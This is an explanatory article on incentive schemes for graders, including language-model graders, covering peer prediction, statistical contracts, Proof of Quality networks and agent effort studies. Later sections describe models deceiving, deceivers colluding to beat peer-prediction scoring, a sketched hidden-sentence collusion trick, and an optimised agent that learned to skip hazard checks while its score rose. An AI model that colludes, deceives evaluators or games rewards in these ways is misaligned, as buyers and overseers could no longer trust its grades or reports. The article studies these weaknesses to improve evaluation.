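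A more general solution is to score graders so that honest reporting is at least as likely as any other strategy to reach any target score. This is stochastic dominance, the property described earlier for rankings. It makes honesty the best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, whether a threshold bonus or a letter grade. The simplest way to achieve it for ordinary grades is a lottery in which the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize. A grader whose score is 70% of the way from the minimum to the maximum wins with probability 0.7, so the best way to win is to maximise the average score.

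A single lottery wastes most of the information in a large batch, cutting the sensitivity of output agreement over 100 submissions to a tenth. The buyer can recover some of this by dividing the submissions into groups, holding a lottery for each and adding up the wins. Even then, the chance-corrected rule does poorly because it uses some of the submissions only to estimate chance agreement.

The paper's own rule, enforced agreement, doesn't need a lottery. The buyer decides in advance how many of each grade a person's reports will contain. If there are too many "good" reports, the buyer changes some of them at random to "bad". The buyer then pays for reports that match a peer's.

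For example, when 95% of submissions are good, honest graders who are 80% accurate report "good" 77% of the time. Under plain output agreement, a lazy grader who always reports "good" would match an honest peer on 77 out of 100 submissions, while an honest grader would match one on only 68. Under enforced agreement, the buyer changes 23 of the lazy grader's reports, chosen at random, to "bad". The lazy grader then matches on about 65, while the honest grader still matches on about 68.

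The guarantee holds when there are only two possible grades, peers are honest, and a peer is more likely to find a grade if the grader found it too. With more grades, honesty no longer dominates, but it can still maximise the average score if the buyer knows how graders' findings are related. Enforced agreement also doesn't prevent graders from all reporting length instead of quality.

The paper then compares budgets in simulations based on a set of human judgements about chemical compounds. Fifty graders each handled 50 of the 500 submissions, so each submission had five graders. The threshold bonus went to graders above the 75th percentile of simulated scores. Combined with enforced agreement, this bonus cost less than the best linear payment, especially when the target effort was high. Enforced agreement was cheapest when the buyer set the quotas to match how often honest graders give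 each grade.

Some reported totals leave out the requirement that pay cover the cost of effort, so they can be lower than what a buyer would have to spend. The simulations also assume that graders who make no effort report independent guesses.

### Measurement integrity

A bonus can motivate everyone and still be unfair to individuals, as when 19% of careful graders get nothing. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) argue in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that peer prediction researchers have given this unfairness too little attention. A student who earned a B would not accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F. Measurement integrity is the degree to which people's actual rewards reflect the quality of their grading.

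Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four submissions per assignment. The students differed in effort and in how harshly they graded, but all reported honestly. For each payment rule, the researchers compared students' total rewards with the squared errors in the grades they gave, using measures such as whether the rewards put students in the right order.

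Two rules performed best: a simple one that penalised the squared distance from the average grade, and a version that used a statistical model to correct for bias and differences in reliability. With enough assignments, the rewards under both correlated nearly perfectly with accuracy. Most peer prediction rules, including the Peer Truth Serum and correlated agreement, did much worse. Two rules that combined peer prediction with the statistical model did better than most.

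The same five rules performed best on data from four terms of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, including 10,857 peer grades. But an algorithm that used the peer grades had set some of the "true" grades, which may have helped the rules that compare grades with a consensus.

The consensus rule is also the kind that failed at CrowdGrader once students began giving everyone top marks. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this weakness separately by having simulated students use strategies such as giving all tens or moving every grade towards the average. They found that the rules that measured accuracy best were also the easiest to exploit. Adding the statistical model made some rules both better at measuring accuracy and harder to exploit, and some of these offered the best balance between the two.

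### Spot-check equivalence

A buyer choosing between peer prediction and trusted grades needs a common unit to compare them. Xu and colleagues define the spot-check equivalence of a peer prediction rule as the share of submissions the buyer would have to check against perfect trusted grades to do as well as the rule does. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than paying at random, and 1 means it is as good as checking everything.

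"Equally well" can refer to sensitivity, measurement integrity or the budget needed in a tournament. Xu and colleagues prove that sensitivity and integrity give the same answer if scores follow bell curves and the group is very large. The buyer can calculate a rule's integrity on a test set with known answers, then search for the check rate that matches it. Without known answers, the buyer can estimate sensitivity by degrading some graders' reports and measuring how far their scores fall.

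The simulations used 50 graders, 500 submissions and four possible answers, with probabilities estimated from online workers' judgements about tweets. Each grader judged 50 submissions and earned a fixed sum for every other grader they outscored. When everyone worked at 60% of full effort, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum performed better than checking 60% of submissions. Correlated agreement and two rules based on mutual information performed slightly worse than checking 50%. These three rules improved as each grader judged more submissions, while output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum stayed the same. Kong's determinant-based rule did poorly because its scores are very noisy.

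All the equivalences were low at low effort and rose quickly as effort increased. To see why in a simpler example, suppose half of the submissions are good, careful graders are 80% accurate, and each grader's score is the number of matches with one peer. If everyone reads everything, the score is as sensitive as checking about 26% of submissions against perfect trusted grades. If everyone reads half and guesses the rest, that falls to about 8%, because the peer's grades become less accurate while the trusted grades don't.

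Peer prediction is therefore better at keeping a diligent group diligent than at improving a lazy one. The simulations test whether effort is stable once everyone is making it, but not how a group would reach that point. They also assume that reports are honest and that graders who make no effort guess independently, so the 60% equivalence is too high for work where graders who only skim can still agree with each other.

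Xu et al. use their results to challenge Gao et al.'s claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They raise three objections. First, Gao et al. fix the reward for each checked submission, although a larger reward would reduce the number of checks. Second, Gao et al. add up payments across submissions instead of using tournaments. Third, the theorem's condition about easier signals gives peer prediction a spot-check equivalence of zero from the start. But Xu et al. accept that such signals exist in many real settings, and that Gao et al.'s criticism could be very strong there.

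## Graders that are language models

When a language model does the grading, the pay goes to its operator, the person or company that runs it. The operator chooses which model to run and how many tokens of reasoning it can produce before giving a grade, and the buyer can't see either choice. Better models and longer reasoning cost the operator more, so these choices are the effort that the buyer has to pay for. This applies both to operators who openly sell AI grading and to people who secretly use AI to grade.

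Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, point out that operators can easily hide their use of a cheap model. Language models give different answers from run to run, so a buyer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it came from a bad model or an unlucky run of a good one.

### Paying by the text token

Suppose a buyer pays $10 per million text tokens. A large model costs the operator $6 per million to run and a small one $1. Careful grading takes 10,000 text tokens per submission:

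| What the operator does | Text tokens billed | Paid by the buyer | Computing cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| Small model | 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.09 |
| Large model, padded reasoning | 30,000 | $0.30 | $0.18 | $0.12 |
| Small model, padded reasoning | 30,000 | $0.30 | $0.03 | $0.27 |

The operator earns least when it does what the buyer wants. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) lists three temptations for the operator: giving long-winded answers, reasoning needlessly on simple problems and secretly using cheaper models. The buyer often can't see the reasoning, so padding is hard to prove.

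A flat fee of $0.10 per grade removes the operator's incentive to pad the reasoning but creates an incentive to cut it short. It also leaves the small model more profitable than the large one.

### Statistical contracts

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen propose paying according to a quality score instead. An automatic evaluator scores each answer, and the contract sets a payment for each score. The buyer knows how often each model gets each score, but all it knows about the models' running costs is that the best model costs at most *b* more than the cheapest.

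They prove that designing the best contract is equivalent to designing a statistical test for whether the best model wrote the answer. The true positive rate is the chance that the best model passes the test, the false negative rate is the chance that it fails, and the false positive rate is the chance that a cheaper model passes. If there are several cheaper models, the test has to work against the one that is hardest to tell apart from the best. The buyer then faces two limits:

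*lowest possible average pay = b ÷ (1 − false positives ÷ true positives)*

*lowest possible maximum payment = b ÷ (1 − false positives − false negatives)*

Suppose the large model costs $0.05 more per answer than the small one. It gets "excellent" 40% of the time, "fair" 40% and "poor" 20%, while the small model gets them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. A buyer who wants the lowest average payment should pay $0.25 for "excellent" and nothing for the other grades, which averages $0.10 per answer. A buyer who wants the smallest maximum payment should pay for "fair" too, which lowers the maximum to about $0.17 but raises the average to about $0.13.

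Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, using the scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gave the models' answers to 80 conversational prompts. When the buyer knew the operator's costs, they had to pay an average of $4.19 per million tokens to get the operator to run the largest model. When the buyer knew only the upper limit on costs, the average payment rose by 15% to $4.82. The dollar figures are rough estimates based on electricity prices, so the percentage is more informative.

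They also compared two sets of programming problems. The easier set needed the more expensive contract because the small models did nearly as well on it as the large one. Similarly, a buyer of grades may have to pay more per submission for easy work, since a good model has little advantage on it.

### Buying a second opinion only when it helps

A careful evaluation can cost more than the answer it evaluates. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the buyer can therefore start with a cheap check and decide from the result whether to pay for a better one. The contract specifies in advance which results trigger the second check and what the operator earns in each case.

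Their main example uses 805 prompts and three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The cheap check is whether the answer is longer than 250 characters. The expensive one is a human comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and an answer that wins this comparison is worth $2 to the buyer. The best contract is:

| Answer | Second check | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long | No | $0.03 |
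| Short, better than the reference | Yes | $0.47 |
| Short, not better than the reference | Yes | $0 |

Under this contract, the operator does best by running GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three. The buyer's net gain after payments and inspection costs averages $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract without a conditional second check.

In the model, the operator chooses a language model but can't change the length of its answers. A real operator could pad a short answer and collect three cents whenever its chance of winning the comparison was below about 6%. The loss to the buyer would be small here, but a buyer who relied more heavily on the cheap check would need one that is harder to fake.

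As with spot checks, a buyer who inspects at random can always save money by inspecting less often and offering a larger prize. Saig and colleagues prove that there is therefore usually no best contract. One does exist if the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, or if inspections can only reduce the operator's pay, as when a buyer takes part of a grader's deposit after a mismatch.

They also applied the method to 500 software bugs, with test results as the signal of quality. When tests were cheap, the best contract required extra tests on work that had passed all the initial ones. As tests became more expensive, it instead required retesting work that had failed them all, and finally required no retesting.

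### Choosing a model and a reasoning budget together

In these contracts the operator chooses only a model. Sreenivas and Larson add the amount of reasoning. They assume that accuracy rises with text tokens, quickly at first and then more slowly:

*accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−k × text tokens))*

*M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and *k* is how fast it gets there. The first text tokens produce no correct answers, so the token count begins after them. The buyer pays the operator a fixed share of the value of the correct answers.

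A larger share makes the operator buy more reasoning, but also has a more abrupt effect. At a certain share, the better model becomes more profitable and the operator switches to it. In one example, the choice is between versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, answering competition mathematics questions. The larger model costs four times as much per text token, a price that Sreenivas and Larson chose so that there would be a switch. Their formula puts the switch at a share of 36.7%. Their fitted values imply the following choices at that point:

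| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible accuracy | 50% | 82% |
| Text tokens the operator buys per question | about 700 | about 590 |
| Resulting accuracy | about 47% | about 70% |

The larger model gives much better answers with fewer text tokens, so a buyer who judged effort by token count would have preferred the smaller one. Raising the share to the switching point also leaves the buyer about 20% better off than under the best contract for the smaller model.

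A program learned by trial and error which model and budget to use, and it switched at 40.9% instead of the predicted 36.7%. For other pairs of models, the learned switching point was usually within 10% to 15% of the prediction. Sreenivas and Larson don't report how much money such contracts would save, and they assume that checking answers costs nothing.

The main obstacle to using any of these contracts for grading is that they all need a separate measure of the quality of the operator's output. When the output is a grade, this normally means a trusted grade, so the contracts are refined versions of spot checks. A buyer can use them to decide how to allocate a limited number of trusted grades, but they can't replace those grades.

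### Proof of Quality networks

Some designs for decentralised AI networks try to work without trusted grades. In a Proof of Quality network, some operators run language models that answer users' questions, and others run small models that grade the answers. The network combines the grades into a consensus score and pays both groups according to it. Checking cryptographically that someone ran a large model correctly still takes a lot of computation, while a small model can grade an answer in a few thousandths of a second.

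Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, simulate such a network. They work for DGrid AI, a company in this field. Grades run from 0 to 10, and a grader's pay is

*agreement weight × (1 − distance from the consensus ÷ 10) − cost weight × running cost*

Running cost is the grader's computing time, rescaled from 0 for the fastest grader to 1 for the slowest. The published averages imply weights of 1 for agreement and 0.3 for running cost.

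This rule pays graders for closeness to the consensus, much as InfiCoEvalChain does, and then charges them for effort. An operator who replaced the fastest grader with the slowest would lose 0.3 in pay and have a larger computing bill. To make up the lost pay, the new grader's scores would have to be three points closer to the consensus than the old one's. Most graders in the simulation were only about one point away from it, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have been enough.

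The rule also pays little extra for accuracy. Tian and colleagues measured quality by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. One grader, whose scores had a correlation of 0.39 with this measure, earned an average of 0.890 per answer. Another, with a correlation of 0.75, earned 0.910, only about 2% more. The slowest grader earned 0.496, but it was also the least accurate, with a correlation of −0.49, so its low pay doesn't show that good work was paid less.

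Average pay was highest, at 0.935, when the network used one grader per answer. The consensus was then that grader's own score, so any score it reported matched perfectly. With five graders, average pay fell to 0.808.

#### Malicious graders and trust weights

The network also keeps a trust weight for each grader. The weight rises when the grader's score is less than five points from the consensus, and falls when it is further away. Five points is half the scale, so almost every score raises the grader's weight. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can drift up to their maximum and stop distinguishing between graders.

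The simulation had five graders and drew three of them for each answer. The table shows how the average pay of the models that answered questions changed when four of the five graders were malicious:

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Average with trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large distortions | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Marking every answer down | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
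| Marking every answer up | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trust weights made almost no difference. The median was better against noise but worse against graders who all pushed in the same direction, because at least two of any three graders were malicious and could together set the median. The median was more useful against honest but inaccurate graders. With all five graders and no attack, the median's correlation with quality was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the plain average.

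None of this work proves that grading carefully is an equilibrium. Tian and colleagues replay recorded scores from fixed programs, so the simulated graders can't choose to save effort. The payment formula also has an uninformative equilibrium. If every grader always reports 7, they all agree and earn more than the accurate graders did, and anyone who reports something else loses money.

#### Better graders for the network

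In *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement among graders indicates a good answer. Agreement's correlation with quality was −0.55 for answers to questions and 0.19 for summaries. They suggest that graders that scored in the wrong direction may have caused the negative figure. Dropping agreement and another unreliable signal raised the combined score's correlation with quality from 0.51 to 0.76. A network that pays for agreement should therefore first check, on work with known answers, that agreement among its graders reflects quality.

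Most of the graders in these simulations compared answers with a reference answer, which a live network wouldn't have. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PoQ-Judge*, trained three small graders that need only the question and the answer:

| Parameters | Time per answer | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.0 ms | 0.47 |
| 22 million | 13.3 ms | 0.68 |
| 184 million | 14.8 ms | 0.75 |

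The largest model graded answers to questions very well, with a correlation of 0.83, but summaries badly, with a correlation of 0.20. Part of the problem may be the measure of quality, since a good summary can use different words from the reference. A staged evaluation, which starts with cheap checks and stops once the result is clear, cut costs by up to 72.7% with a modest loss of quality.

These results give a network better graders to choose from, but operators still decide which grader they actually run. An operator who promises to run the largest grader but secretly runs the smallest saves over 90% of the computing time, and Tian and colleagues don't test whether the payments would deter this.

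### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score language models without trusted answers. Two or more models answer a question, and another model acts as a forecaster. To score model A, the forecaster estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after reading A's:

*A's score = log(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − log(probability before)*

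A scores 1.10 if its answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. The models take turns in each role, and A's final score is an average over all the others. The forecaster's first estimate replaces the chance term used in earlier rules, so the buyer doesn't need other submissions to calculate that term.

The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help a forecaster predict both right answers and common mistakes. A wrong or empty answer gives the forecaster little useful information.

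#### What the theorems cover

The main theorem assumes that all the models, including the forecaster, have the same beliefs about how honest answers relate to each other. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any model more.

A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as each model's beliefs are drawn independently from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and forecasters. For example, if beliefs vary moderately and a question has four possible answers, the guarantee requires about 720 models and 720 forecasters for a tolerance of half a point and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, and the experiments used only a handful.

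Neither theorem includes a cost of effort. They show that a model which already has an answer does best by reporting it, but not that an operator would pay for the reasoning needed to find a good one. However, when versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered 37,079 questions, the larger versions tended to score higher, so an operator might earn more by running a larger model. Qiu and colleagues don't calculate how much a buyer would have to pay per point to cover the extra cost.

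#### Weak forecasters

Peer prediction worked best when the forecaster was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues compared it with asking a model to judge each answer. When the answering models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size and some had instructions to deceive, the judge's scores identified the honest models less well than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the answering models were over 100 times larger than the forecaster.

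Their explanation is that a strong forecaster can work out the answer without help, so it gains little from reading another model's answer. A weak forecaster depends on what it reads, so a helpful answer improves its forecast a lot and a misleading one harms it more.

They also used the scores for training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the forecaster had only 135 million parameters.

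The results were uneven, however. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered a question, the honest one scored higher 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the models. The scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a forecaster of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Asking a 7-billion-parameter judge directly gave a correlation of 0.24, so a buyer with a capable judge may do better without peer prediction. The rule also worked much better in mathematics than in the humanities, where buyers are less likely to have answers they can check.

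#### Collusion

The theorems cover the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues tested larger numbers of deceivers in groups of four models. With a 7-billion-parameter forecaster, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but deceivers scored higher once they made up half the group or more. With a weaker forecaster, honest models usually still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed when there were three. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

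Operators could also collude without lying about the answer. Suppose two of them have their models begin each answer with the same unusual sentence, chosen by a secret calculation from the question. A forecaster without access to the secret assigns the sentence a very low probability at first, and a much higher one once one answer containing it is provided. Both operators then get a high score for a sentence that has nothing to do with quality. The same weakness lets graders earn money by agreeing on length.

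### Models that make the same mistakes

Operators may give the same wrong grades without colluding, because many of them will run the same few models. Two copies of one model often make the same mistake, and models from different companies can share mistakes too, since they learn from much of the same text.

Suppose 70% of submissions are good and a popular model grades 80% of them correctly. Two graders with that accuracy who make independent errors average 0.15 points under the chance-corrected rule. If both run the popular model, and it always gives the same grade to the same submission, they average 0.47. The buyer then pays about three times as much, although the second grade adds no information.

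When graders share errors, an operator can also score lower after switching to a better model. Suppose everyone else runs the popular model, and one operator switches to a model that is right 95% of the time and makes independent errors. The operator's score falls from 0.47 to 0.23, although its grades are much better. It would need a trusted grade to show that it was right where it disagreed with the others.

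Using more graders doesn't help if they all run the same popular model, because the majority of three identical graders is right no more often than one of them. An adaptive contract that buys a trusted grade only when graders disagree would never check the mistakes they share.

The buyer could run the popular model itself and pay only for agreement that the model's answers don't explain, as Zhang and colleagues proposed for detecting people who copy from AI. Operators running the popular model would then earn nothing. But an operator with a better model would also earn nothing while all its peers ran the popular one, so nobody would have a reason to switch first.

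Qiu and colleagues tested whether their rule just rewards similar answers. They used honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, and weaker forecasters still separated the two groups better. This is good evidence that the rule measures more than a shared style. It doesn't show what happens when honest models make the same mistake, and models trained on the same text are unlikely to have the independent beliefs that the second theorem requires.

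### Whether language agents work for their teammates

So far we have assumed that the model does whatever its operator set it up to do. But language models increasingly work as agents that choose their own steps, so an operator can pay for a good model and still get little effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether such agents will give something up to help a teammate.

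In the game, each of two agents must choose from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. An agent can either spend points to look up its teammate's unsafe option and post a warning, or earn points by answering an easy question of its own.

One version of the experiment isolates the incentive by scripting the teammate's behaviour. The easy question is worth 0.35 points. Looking up the hazard ensures that the team succeeds, which is worth 1 point in total, and the agent receives a share of that point. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore look up the hazard if

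*its share of the team's point > 0.35 + cost of looking*

The effort condition applies here too. If looking lowers the agent's payoff by 0.10 points, the agent needs a share of more than 45% to benefit from looking, although the team as a whole gains whatever the share.

Three of the five leading models in this experiment followed the formula closely: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Across nine costs, the share at which they began to look differed from the formula's by 0.01 to 0.03 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol always looked when the share was just large enough and never when it was just too small.

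The other two, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, looked more than half the time at every share and cost in the test. Fable 5 looked in 98% of the cases where looking would lose it points. It had calculated the payoffs correctly, and it sometimes wrote that it accepted the loss to keep the teammate safe.

That generosity depended on the setting. When both agents were language models and played the whole game, Fable 5 looked up the hazard 56% of the time if no points were deducted for looking, but only 6% if 0.15 points were deducted. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that works hard in one test will also work hard on a slightly different job.

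The agents played for points in a game, not for money. Some models adjusted their effort to the rewards they were told about, so an operator might get more work from an agent by describing the reward differently. The results don't show how agents behave when only their operator gets paid.

Malenfant also found that rewarding results can teach an agent to skip the work. An automatic method rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's instructions to increase its score in the game. The team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but agents looked up the hazard in only 0.3% of cases, down from 51%. In the training games, the unsafe option always had the highest advertised value, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

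An optimised grader could learn a similar shortcut from the buyer's test questions and keep earning full pay until the submissions changed. As a remedy, Malenfant proposes training agents on pairs of games that look identical but have different hazards, and rewarding a look only when it changes the outcome.
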